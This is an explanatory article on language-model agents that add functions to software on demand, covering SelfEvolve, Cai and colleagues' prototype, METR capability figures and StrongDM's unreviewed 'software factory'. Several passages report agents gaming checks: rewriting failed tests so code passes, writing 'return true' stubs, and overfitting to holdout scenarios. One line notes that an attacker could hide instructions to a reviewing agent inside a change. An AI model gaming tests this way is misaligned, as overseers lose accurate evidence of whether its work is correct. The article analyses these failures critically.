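# Software that extends itself: how language-model agents add functions on demand, and how far the result can be trusted

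## What self-extending software is

Self-extending software writes new functions while it runs, in response to users' requests. *AI-Driven Self-Evolving Software* (Cai, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that started with no functions. A user asked it for the weather in Beijing over the next two days. The program had no function for fetching a forecast, so it wrote a short Python file that queries a public weather service, tested the file, stored it and answered, all without a programmer. When the user then asked about London, the program found that file and ran it with a different city.

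*Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) defines self-extension as "the autonomous addition of new capabilities during execution". Its example is a Netflix viewer who asks what people in the same city are watching. Today the viewer gets an error or nothing, and a developer might add the feature in a later release. A self-extending program would build the feature on the spot, and the only human involved would be the viewer, who would probably never look at the code.

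### The working parts

An agent did the work in the Beijing case. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools for reading files, writing code and running commands. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it turns that text into actions, feeds the results back and supplies instructions and memory. This code is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. A self-extending program usually has several agents built on the same model, including a generator, which writes the new code, and a validator, which decides whether the program accepts it.

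Validators rely mostly on tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. The source of the expected output is called the test oracle, and finding one is often the hard part. One SelfEvolve task is to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, where mathematics is the oracle because anyone can check a proposed answer. A weather forecast has no fixed right answer that a test could store. Without consulting a second weather service, a test can confirm little more than that the code returned plausible temperatures for two days.

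Programmers also rerun old tests after each change to catch regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it. Sandboxes and pull requests limit the harm that unvetted code can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment where code runs without reaching the rest of the system. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for checking before anyone merges it, and this is usually when a reviewer can reject the change. The Beijing program had no such review stage and added any code that passed the validator's tests.

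Researchers often score these systems by Pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves with the first answer it submits. SelfEvolve scored 92.7%, or 51 successes in 55 runs over eleven tasks. The system could go through as many as six rounds of writing and testing before it submitted an answer, so Pass@1 measures the result of the whole process, and the generator's first draft may be much worse.

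### Four things that can change

The phrase "software that changes itself" covers at least four different events.

The mildest form of self-extension adds a new function and leaves all existing code unchanged. Fahim and colleagues consider only this case.

Self-modification goes further than adding functions, because it changes existing code. In practice, a program can easily move from one to the other. The generator in Cai and colleagues' prototype may either write new code or alter an earlier implementation, so a program that began by only adding functions could soon be rewriting them.

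An agent can also change its own scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and agents in the systems it reviews revise all four. A recent example is DeepSeek Harness, an open-source scaffold from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek Harness 真正赌的不是插件，而是AI 能不能修改自己* (王, 2026), nearly every part of it, including the agent's own loop, is a replaceable plug-in, and its code includes a demonstration of an agent modifying the system it runs on.

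Last, the model's weights can change. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, notes that "recursive self-improvement" may mean a model rewriting its weights directly or, more broadly, improving the training and deployment systems that lead to a better successor.

The first three are the subject here. In each, the change is code or text, which people can read, test and undo. Ren and colleagues likewise describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, which they say bring slower but more stable gains. New weights raise different problems, since nobody can review a few billion altered numbers line by line.

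Even the first three overlap. When SelfEvolve accepts a function, it also adds a description of the function to the agents' list of tools and a line to their prompts about when to call it. Under Ren and colleagues' classification, these additions are a scaffold change. Adding functions this way therefore gradually changes the agents that will write later ones.

### From switching parts to writing them

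Programs that modify themselves are much older than language models. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could generate, modify and test. Ren and colleagues point out that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. They take this criticism from a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of their survey. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

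Software engineers, meanwhile, were building something more modest and much more useful, called self-adaptive software. Such a program monitors itself and rearranges its parts when conditions change. The standard design is a loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan, execute. Suppose a sudden surge of readers slows down a news site. The program monitors how fast pages load, analyses the delay and finds that it exceeds an agreed limit, plans a response by choosing between renting more servers and dropping the pictures, executes that choice, and resumes monitoring. It can switch to a text-only page because a programmer wrote that page in advance, probably along with the rule for when to use it. If the surge is of a kind that nobody foresaw, the program has no suitable option to choose. Fahim and colleagues make the same criticism of self-adaptive software, that it reconfigures existing components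 and gives little support for creating new ones.

Language models removed that restriction, because they can write the missing part. Ren and colleagues recount that earlier self-modifying systems had to search through vast spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, where almost every random change is useless. A language model can turn a description in ordinary language into code that is at least a reasonable attempt. The loop now usually starts with a user's request instead of a sensor reading, and its planning step can end in a decision to write new code. This removes a safeguard of the older systems, in which a person had written, and presumably tested, every part that the loop could select.

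### How capable coding agents are now

How much this matters depends on how well agents write code. The most widely cited measure of this is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work unattended.

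METR published the latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In May it had warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A programmer might need an hour to write the Beijing weather function, so by this measure agents have been able to write such functions for some time.

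The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tenfold increases are not equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

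For software that extends itself unattended, the bigger difficulty is that the horizon is measured at 50% success, while most people expect something near 99% from a program they use every day. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%, because measuring that accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Retrying failed tasks is not a dependable fix either. On tasks close to the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent only on the rest.

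Unlike most work, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse in companies' internal tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He is criticizing the extrapolations used in forecasts, so the ratios do not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its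 employees.

Companies use agents for a great deal of their programming. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure counts only code that passed whatever checks precede a merge, and excludes agent-written code that people or tests rejected. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes agents that work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people judge which results to pursue.

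The models are still weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The newest models do better at this than those of a year ago. Designing an AI evaluation is much harder than a validator's job of testing a weather function, but both involve deciding what would count as success.

### What "reliable" means

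People who call a self-extending program reliable may mean any of four things, and a change to the program can satisfy one but not another.

**Does the change do what the user wanted?** A change can match the user's request exactly and still not do what the user wanted. Cai and colleagues' prototype also built an expense recorder with the fields the user had asked for, which were date, amount, category and notes. It has no currency field, so a user who recorded dinners in yuan and then flew to London could end up with a total that adds yuan to pounds.

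**Is it correct?** Code is correct if it meets its specification, the statement of what it must do, on every input it may receive. A weather function, for example, must meet its specification even when the city is misspelt or the weather service is down. A few passing tests are evidence of correctness, and the strength of that evidence depends on the inputs tested and the oracle used to judge the outputs.

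Self-extension can stop an agent from doing tasks it used to handle, even though it changes no existing code. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measures what happens to agents as their scaffold gains tools, skills and specialist sub-agents. With the model unchanged, leading agents sometimes began to fail tasks they had previously solved. The largest drop, after sub-agents were added, was 34.7% on backward transfer, a measure of how much later additions damage earlier skills. This is probably because each new component gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong one.

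Code that an agent writes may be unsafe to run. Cai and colleagues' prototype wrote a script that deleted a downloaded file, as the user wanted, but the same script with the wrong path would delete something else. Code can also give the right answer while doing harm, for instance by sending private data to an outside service, and tests that check only the output will miss this.

Researchers and engineers disagree about what should settle these questions before a change goes live. Some would rely on automated checks, with nobody reading the code. Others would let agents add anything around a fixed core that the agents cannot alter. A stricter group wants a mathematical proof that the new code meets its specification. Many would still have a person approve every change.

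## How a program adds a function on request

Two prototypes show how self-extension works in practice. Cai and colleagues published theirs in October 2025, and Fahim and colleagues presented SelfEvolve in a short conference paper in April 2026. Both follow the steps of the Beijing weather example but differ most in how they test the new function. The earlier prototype writes several versions of the function and keeps one that behaves like most of the others. SelfEvolve writes tests first and revises a single version until it passes them.

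### From a request to a stored function

Cai and colleagues divide the work among a Leader, a Data Manager, a Code Generator and a Code Validator. The Leader is the agent that communicates with the user. When a request arrives, it queries the Data Manager about what the program can already do, and it may run an existing function to check whether the result answers the request.

The Data Manager keeps the program's files in a tree of folders and attaches a short description to each. The agents receive this annotated tree as structured text, because the full code of a growing program would soon exceed what a model can read at once. The Leader therefore has to choose functions largely by their descriptions. If the description of the Beijing weather file had mentioned only Beijing, the Leader might have missed it when the user asked about London.

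When nothing suitable exists, the Leader tells the Code Generator what is missing. The Generator can read existing files and install any packages it needs. It writes the code, or changes an existing file, and records where the file is, what it is for and how to use it. The Code Validator then tests the code. If the code passes, the Data Manager stores it with the rest of the program, and the Leader runs it and turns the result into a reply. If the code fails, the Validator sends the errors to the Generator, which tries again. The published design sets no limit on the number of attempts.

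The Leader also does some of the work itself. After the Generator had written the expense recorder, the user typed that dinner on 1 September had cost 58 yuan. The Leader picked out the date, amount and category and passed them to the recorder, which added a line to a data file. When the user later asked for a summary, the Leader read the file and totalled the spending by category. Cai and colleagues do not mention any test of those totals.

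### Choosing a program without an answer key

The Validator is also a language model, so the tests it writes may be wrong. If a test specified the wrong output, the Validator would reject correct code and the Generator would then change a working program. Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving expected outputs out of the tests. The Generator independently writes N candidate programs, the Validator writes K inputs, and the system runs every candidate on every input and compares the results. They adapted a method that *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced for choosing one program from many.

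The rule uses three quantities. For any two candidates p and q:

mismatch(p, q) = 1 if p and q give different results on at least one of the K inputs, and 0 if they agree on all of them

risk(p) = the sum of mismatch(p, q) over all N candidates q

errors(p) = the number of inputs on which p ends in an error

The system picks the candidate with the lowest risk. If several candidates share the lowest risk, it picks the one with the fewest errors.

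A "result" here includes the printed output and any changes the program made to files or to the environment it runs in. The script that deleted a downloaded file printed nothing, so the Validator checked that several candidates had all deleted the same file.

The rule is a vote. Two candidates with no mismatch behave identically on every input, so the candidates fall into groups. A candidate's risk is N minus the size of its group, so the largest group has the lowest risk. All members of a group have the same number of errors, so the error count can only break ties between groups of equal size. Cai and colleagues do not specify which member of the winning group to take. Shi and colleagues take the program to which the model gave the highest probability.

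Voting helps when most candidates are right, or when the wrong ones are wrong in different ways. If each of five programs independently has a 70% chance of being correct, at least three will be correct about 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 32%, although two correct programs can still win if the other three all give different answers. The programs are unlikely to be independent when one model writes all five.

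The method improves on taking a single answer. On Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, Shi and colleagues raised accuracy from 50.8% to 63.6% by choosing among 25 programs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tried a vote that gives programs partial credit for agreeing on some of the inputs. With 64 candidates from a small open model, accuracy on harder programming problems rose from 30.8% to 41.2%. At least one candidate was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so on 7.7% of them the vote chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. Launer and colleagues also found that the models often agreed on wrong solutions.

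### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a bill equally, and the Validator tries it on 100.00 shared among three people. The Generator has written five candidates:

| Candidate | Shares | Sum of shares | Disagrees with | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33 | 99.99 | D, E | 2 |
| B | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33 | 99.99 | D, E | 2 |
| C | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33 | 99.99 | D, E | 2 |
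| D | 33.34, 33.33, 33.33 | 100.00 | A, B, C | 3 |
| E | 33.34, 33.33, 33.33 | 100.00 | A, B, C | 3 |

Programs A, B and C divide by three and round each share, which loses a cent. D and E give the leftover cent to the first person. The rule picks A, B or C because their risk is 2, compared with 3 for D and E. The error count cannot change this because it only breaks ties, and none of the five programs crashes.

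A more revealing test input can make the choice of program worse. If the Validator had tried only splitting 90.00 among three people, all five programs would have returned shares of 30.00. With every risk at 0, a random pick would be correct two times in five. Adding the 100.00 bill exposes the difference between the programs, and the rule then chooses a wrong one every time.

A test that the shares must sum to the total rejects A, B and C immediately, and whoever writes it does not need to decide who should pay the extra cent. This is property-based testing, in which a programmer states something that must hold for every input and a tool generates random inputs to look for a violation. Random bills would soon include one that does not divide evenly. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) traces the method to QuickCheck, a testing tool from 2000. A program that charges one person 100.00 and the others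 nothing also passes the sum test, so the tests need a second property, for instance that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Finding good properties is the main obstacle to using the method, according to *Spec-Driven PBT*. In the bill example, a person or a model has to think of the leftover cent before the test exists.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends a second criterion in addition to the vote count, and argues that a system should not choose an answer when support for the leading one is too weak. The rule in Cai and colleagues' prototype has no minimum level of support. If five candidates behave in five different ways, each has a risk of 4, and the rule still returns one of them.

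The remedy for a failed selection depends on its cause. In the bill example, the outputs already contained the evidence, because three times 33.33 is not 100.00, but the rule did not use it. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes this from two other cases, in which the tests fail to separate right programs from wrong ones or no candidate is right. In its experiments on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, 57% of the tasks still had no correct candidate after 500 attempts, so no voting rule can help with them.

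A wrong majority can outvote a correct program, though this was uncommon when *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) tested a very similar rule with three Gemini models from Google on two benchmarks of short Python problems. That rule groups programs in the same way but prefers the largest group that runs without errors. It passed over an available correct program 119 times, and such failures affected less than 3% of problems on average, although the problems were small and clearly specified. The failures were also systematic, as 34 of the 52 problems involved had them in more than one configuration of model, effort setting and benchmark. In 88 of the 119 cases, the model answered correctly when asked once and made to always take the most probable next word, so a single answer produced this way would have been better than a vote.

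Better inputs usually help, though they did not in the bill example. Using a different source of inputs changed accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points, while Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between their rule and two other ways of counting agreement. The best inputs came from a model that first named categories of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then filled in values for each.

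Another weakness is that Cai and colleagues' formula, read literally, treats two crashes as matching results. Suppose the weather service is down during testing, and three of five candidates crash while the other two report the outage properly. The three that crash agree with each other, so they each have a risk of 2 and beat the two sound programs, which each have a risk of 3. The error count would favour the sound programs, but the rule uses it only to break ties. Shi and colleagues avoid this by counting a crashed program as different from every other program, including others that crashed. The three crashing candidates then have a risk of 4 each, and the sound ones win.

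### Writing the tests first

Fahim and colleagues based SelfEvolve not on voting but on test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code that has to pass them. In the paper's example, a user asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors.

The request goes first to the dispatcher, an agent that searches the library of existing functions. The dispatcher finds a function for multiplying matrices but none for eigenvalues, so it turns the request into a short specification with a function name, compute_eigenvalues, and a one-line statement of what the function must do.

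The generator uses this specification to write tests with inputs and expected outputs, then writes code to pass them. It has access to the library, so the new function can call the existing matrix multiplication function. The model's instructions call for thorough coverage but don't specify the number of tests.

Next, the system runs the tests, and an agent that Fahim and colleagues call the intermediate adjudicator reads the results. If a test has failed, the adjudicator rejects the code and explains why. In the example, it reports that the function should have returned 2.0 and 3.0 but returned 1.7 and 3.4, and suggests numerical instability as the cause. The generator receives this explanation and starts another round. It writes new tests as well as new code each time, so in principle it can get past a failed test by changing the test.

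If the code passes, another component reads the finished function and writes a second set of tests for its particular weak points, such as error handling and unusual inputs. The executor runs these tests in a sandbox, as a separate process, and stops them after 30 seconds in case the code never finishes. The final adjudicator reads the output and either accepts the function or sends it back with an explanation. The limit of six rounds covers both adjudicators together.

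Both adjudicators are language models, which seems an odd choice for deciding whether every test passed. Ordinary code can check that, and a model might misread the output. A model is more useful for explaining a failure to the generator, so the design could keep the models for explanations and use ordinary code to decide whether the tests passed.

Expected outputs give SelfEvolve a stronger check than a vote, but only if they are correct. For example, if the model writes a test for a bill-splitting function that expects 33.33 three times, the flawed program passes and a correct one fails. Fahim and colleagues use the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for the code and both sets of tests, and they acknowledge that the tests may share the code's mistakes. They give each component separate instructions and a fresh call to the model. This keeps the reasoning behind the code out of the tests, but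 an error learned in training would affect both.

A property test would also help here, because the eigenvalues of a matrix must add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. In the example, the correct eigenvalues add up to 5.0 and the faulty ones to 5.1, so a test could reject the faulty answer even if the correct one were unknown. Fahim and colleagues say that the dispatcher could produce formal conditions like this, but they kept the specification simple in this first version.

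### Loading the function and using it again

After SelfEvolve adds an accepted function to its library, it has to make the function available without a restart. A Python program normally reads a file of code only once, when it first imports the file, so SelfEvolve uses Python's standard importlib.reload function to read the file again while the program is running.

The documentation for Python's *importlib* describes the limits of reloading. The command runs the file's code again and updates the names defined in that file, but does not update references to the old code elsewhere in the program. Suppose the expense program's summary page imported the bill-splitting function directly at startup, and an agent later fixes the lost cent and reloads the file. New calls made through the file use the corrected function, but the summary page keeps losing cents until it imports the function again.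 Objects created from an old class also keep the old behaviour, and if the new version of a file leaves out a function, the old function remains available.

These limits matter little while a program only adds functions, because nothing refers to a new function yet. They become a problem once agents change existing code, as the Code Generator in Cai and colleagues' prototype may do. The way SelfEvolve runs functions also gives it some protection. After storing the eigenvalue function, the dispatcher calls it with the user's original matrix, and the executor runs it in a separate process, which would normally load the current version of the file. The dispatcher then puts the result into words for the user.

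The program may be able to meet the next request with a function it already has. Reuse saves time, and a correction to the function reaches every part of the program that calls it. If the program fails to find its existing bill-splitting function and writes a second one, it may later correct only one of them.

How often agents reuse their own work varies widely between systems. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that proves theorems and saves lemmas, or intermediate results, for use in later proofs. It found only one case of a lemma being reused by name in 189 successful proofs. *LAGO* (2026) reports frequent reuse by agents that keep a library of skills. Over 150 tasks, they took a skill from the library 276 times and created a new one 51 times, a reuse rate of 84.4%. But the library already held 123 skills at the start, and the rate measures how often agents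 retrieved a skill, not whether it helped.

A good library helps only if the agent opens it, and agents sometimes don't. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gave eight models an existing, professionally used library and told them to use it and write little code of their own. In 24% of the trials, the agent never opened the library. Raising the effort setting from low to high increased the pass rate from 51.4% to 84.5%, and one model, Luna, read 15 library files instead of 2.

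SelfEvolve's successor has a similar problem. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) reports that 7 of the new system's 31 test failures involved code that did not call functions the system had generated earlier. The dispatcher also searches the library only once, before later components clarify what the user wants, so a vague request may lead the program to build a function it already has.

### What the trials found

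Cai and colleagues tried their prototype on four scenarios: the weather forecast, the expense recorder, the downloading and deleting of files, and the conversion of a document from Markdown (a simple notation for formatted text) into a web page. The three student authors judged the results themselves and report success in all four. They do not say how many times they ran each scenario or how often the Generator needed another attempt. The trial shows that the design can work, but it does not support the claim that the prototype works "reliably".

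The SelfEvolve trial is more informative because it has repeated runs and comparisons. Fahim and colleagues made up eleven tasks and ran each five times. Integration tasks required a function that works with an existing codebase of 577 to 783 lines. Compositional tasks built on functions created earlier, and data-processing tasks involved 50 to 100 records. The comparison systems were AgentCoder, AutoGen and MetaGPT, which also divide programming among several agents. AutoGen's agents converse with each other, MetaGPT's take the roles of a development team, and AgentCoder has one agent to write the code and others to design and run tests. The table gives the number of successful runs.

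| Tasks | Runs | AgentCoder | AutoGen | MetaGPT | SelfEvolve without test-first generation | SelfEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| Compositional | 15 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Data processing | 20 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| All | 55 | 0 | 17 | 15 | 40 | 51 |

Fahim and colleagues describe SelfEvolve's advantage over AutoGen as a "61.8% improvement". This is a difference in percentage points, since SelfEvolve succeeded in 92.7% of runs and AutoGen in 30.9%. The relative improvement is 200%, because SelfEvolve succeeded three times as often.

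Neither figure is a good measure of how well the systems write code, because these tasks required code that fits into an existing program straight away, and the three comparison systems produce code for a developer to integrate later. According to Fahim and colleagues' own feature comparison, AgentCoder cannot analyse a codebase, move between files or work out where to import code from. Its score of 0 out of 55 probably reflects this mismatch more than poor programming. AutoGen failed every integration run, but on compositional tasks it did as well as the version of SelfEvolve without test-first generation.

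That version of SelfEvolve is a fairer comparison because everything else in the program stayed the same. Test-first generation raised the number of successful runs from 40 to 51 and cut the average number of rounds from 4.7 to 2.2. Runs were limited to six rounds, so an average of 4.7 means that many came close to the limit. The largest gain was on integration tasks, where the success rate rose from 65% to 90%. This is good evidence that the additional stage helps, but we can't tell which part of it helps, because Fahim and colleagues removed the early tests and the intermediate adjudicator together. Most of the lead over AutoGen comes from something else, since SelfEvolve was already 23 runs ahead without this stage and gained only 11 more from it.

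Even if all 55 runs were independent, the 51 successes behind the 92.7% figure would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 83% and 97%. Five runs of the same task are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Fahim and colleagues also wrote the tests that decided whether a run had succeeded, and some were loose. One required only that an average rating fall between 3.0 and 5.0, so a function that returned 4.1 instead of 3.7 would have passed. To reduce this risk, they also reviewed the generated code by hand.

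Fahim and colleagues do not report how many of the four failed runs gave up after six rounds and how many accepted a faulty function. The difference matters to users because a program that gives up is merely unhelpful, while one that accepts a faulty function will give wrong answers until someone notices.

A later trial suggests that the score depends heavily on the kind of request. Fahim and Ferrari ran a replica of SelfEvolve four times on each of 72 new requests written in a user's words, and it succeeded in 163 of 288 runs, or 56.6%. Some of the codebases were also much larger, with up to about 3,100 lines, and a language model now judged success against a list of yes-or-no questions. But the replica also succeeded in only 87 of 176 runs on expanded versions of the eleven original projects. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. One of the original requests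 gave the function's name, the data file to read and a configuration setting, which few users would think to mention. SelfEvolve's successor adds a stage that interprets vague requests, and it succeeded in 257 of 288 runs on the same 72 requests.

Both of these prototypes from Fahim's group use GPT-4.1, and Cai and colleagues used o3. Both models are from OpenAI and date from 2025. Current models write better code, so the same designs would probably score higher today, but they would still lack regression tests. Fahim and colleagues deliberately kept the tasks independent and did not check whether a new function had broken anything else. Their successor system does no regression testing either, and Fahim and Ferrari warn that a new function could break existing ones through shared data or dependencies between functions. For example, an expense recorder and a later currency converter that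 write to the same file could each pass their own tests and still corrupt each other's records.

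## The case for automated checks without human review

In both Cai and colleagues' prototype and SelfEvolve, a language model writes the tests and nobody has to read the new code. Some engineers now build commercial software in much the same way. They agree that an agent's own tests are weak evidence, but they would rather build stronger automatic checks than ask people to read the code. They call this arrangement a software factory, and a "lights-off" or "dark" factory if nobody reads the code.

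StrongDM, whose software controls access to other companies' systems, holds the strictest version of this view. Its three-person AI team started work in July 2025. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, states the team's two rules: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be ...". People still decide what the software should do. The team followed these rules to build a product that manages users' permissions across several connected services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, writes in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code written by a model.

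### Why ordinary tests were not enough

The team began without tests and did not get far. Tests helped, but the agents soon took shortcuts. McCarthy gives the example of a function that contains only "return true". If a function is meant to check whether an employee may open the payroll file, and the only test uses an employee who has permission, then a function that approves everyone will pass.

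More tests of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the agents, like SelfEvolve's generator, could rewrite a test to match their code. Ordinary tests also check for one exact result. That works for a function that adds up expenses, but much of StrongDM's software contains language models, which can word a good answer in many ways.

### Scenarios, satisfaction and copied services

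The team replaced tests with scenarios. A scenario is an end-to-end user story, often stored outside the codebase, and a language model judges whether the software handled it well. For example, a new accountant asks for the payroll folder, her manager approves, and she can open it while a colleague in marketing still cannot. A scenario covers only what users would notice, so it stays valid when the agents reorganize the code.

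The team also stopped asking whether every test had passed. McCarthy defines "satisfaction" as the share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that would likely satisfy the user. If the team ran 200 scenarios five times each and the judge approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%. The 30 failures could be spread across many scenarios that fail occasionally, or they could come from six that fail every time. If one of those six checks that a dismissed employee loses access, 97% is a bad result, so a team would need to look at each scenario's results as well as the total.

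McCarthy compares scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned a general pattern or memorized its examples. The comparison is only partly right, because a holdout set loses its value when researchers use it repeatedly to choose the next version and gradually fit the model to it. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents receive feedback on their output and keep working until the holdout scenarios pass and stay passing. They could therefore fit their software to the scenarios even if they never read them. A fresh set of scenarios, used once at the end, would be a better measure.

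To run scenarios that involve Slack or Google Drive, the team built working copies of six outside services, which it calls digital twins. Willison explains that agents received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that imitates the service. The agents aimed for full compatibility with the popular code libraries developers use to connect to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compared each copy with the live service until it found no more differences.

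With the copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without exceeding a service's usage limits, repeat a run under identical conditions, and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live system. Likewise, a validator could switch off a copy of the weather service to see whether the Beijing function reports the outage or crashes. But a copy may stop matching the real service after the two were last compared. navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a guide by a founding member of the team, lists this slow drift among the ways a factory can fail. All the scenarios could then pass while the product fails for its customers.

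All this testing costs money. McCarthy suggests a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and says the methods interest him far less at that price.

### From compounding error to compounding correctness

McCarthy traces the team's confidence to October 2024, when Anthropic revised its Claude 3.5 model. Before that, he writes, agents that kept working on a program accumulated misunderstandings, duplicated code and incompatible libraries until the program collapsed. With the new model, long coding runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". Conffab's *StrongDM Software Factory* (2026) describes the accompanying graph, which has a rising line labelled 1.01 and a falling line labelled 0.99. If those are the factors by which quality changes at each step, 100 steps would multiply quality by 2.7 or by 0.37.

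A slightly better model could make that much difference because agents build on their own earlier work. Suppose that in each round of work, agents add three faults and repair two for every 100 already in the program. The number of faults then grows by 1% a round, and 100 faults become almost 2,000 after 300 rounds. If a better model repairs four instead of two, the number shrinks by 1% a round, and about five remain after 300 rounds.

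However, the agents can repair only the faults that their checks reveal. If no scenario triggers a fault, later code can build on it, and a better model will not necessarily help. The claim therefore depends on the scenarios as much as on the model. McCarthy bases it on his team's experience and gives no measurements.

### Why not have a person read the code as well?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that having someone read each change would add little for a team that already has good scenarios. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors and mainly help to spread knowledge and keep code maintainable. Agents also write more code than people can read, and even their faulty code looks plausible. A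 reviewer with a long queue approves a change because it looks right and the tests pass, which Monperrus thinks gives only the appearance of assurance. He would have a second, independent agent review the code instead.

Unlike StrongDM, he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He also concedes that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and that an attacker could hide instructions to that agent inside a change.

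*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents review code, using 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had found all of them, half during review and half only after the code had been merged. Agents reviewed the changes that had introduced the bugs, without being told that there was anything to find. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. An agent using Opus 4.6, a model five months older, did so in 47.7%.

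Human reviewers scored exactly 50% only because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and bugs that people had noticed only after merging. The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human review had missed, but it also missed about a fifth of those that reviewers had caught. Together, the human reviewers and the agent would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs.

This supports Monperrus's claim that agents can do much of a reviewer's work, but not his claim that the human reviewer has become redundant. The agents' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large company codebases, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines. Newer models would probably score higher on both sets. The test covers only agents that review code, and they spent most of their time reading and seldom ran anything. StrongDM's scenarios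 run the finished software, so they should catch some faults that such a reviewer misses.

### OpenAI's million lines

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time hand-coding would have taken, and says that hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

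A million lines in five months is about 6,600 lines a day, weekends included, far more than three people could read carefully. The team's engineers may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises the code until they all approve it.

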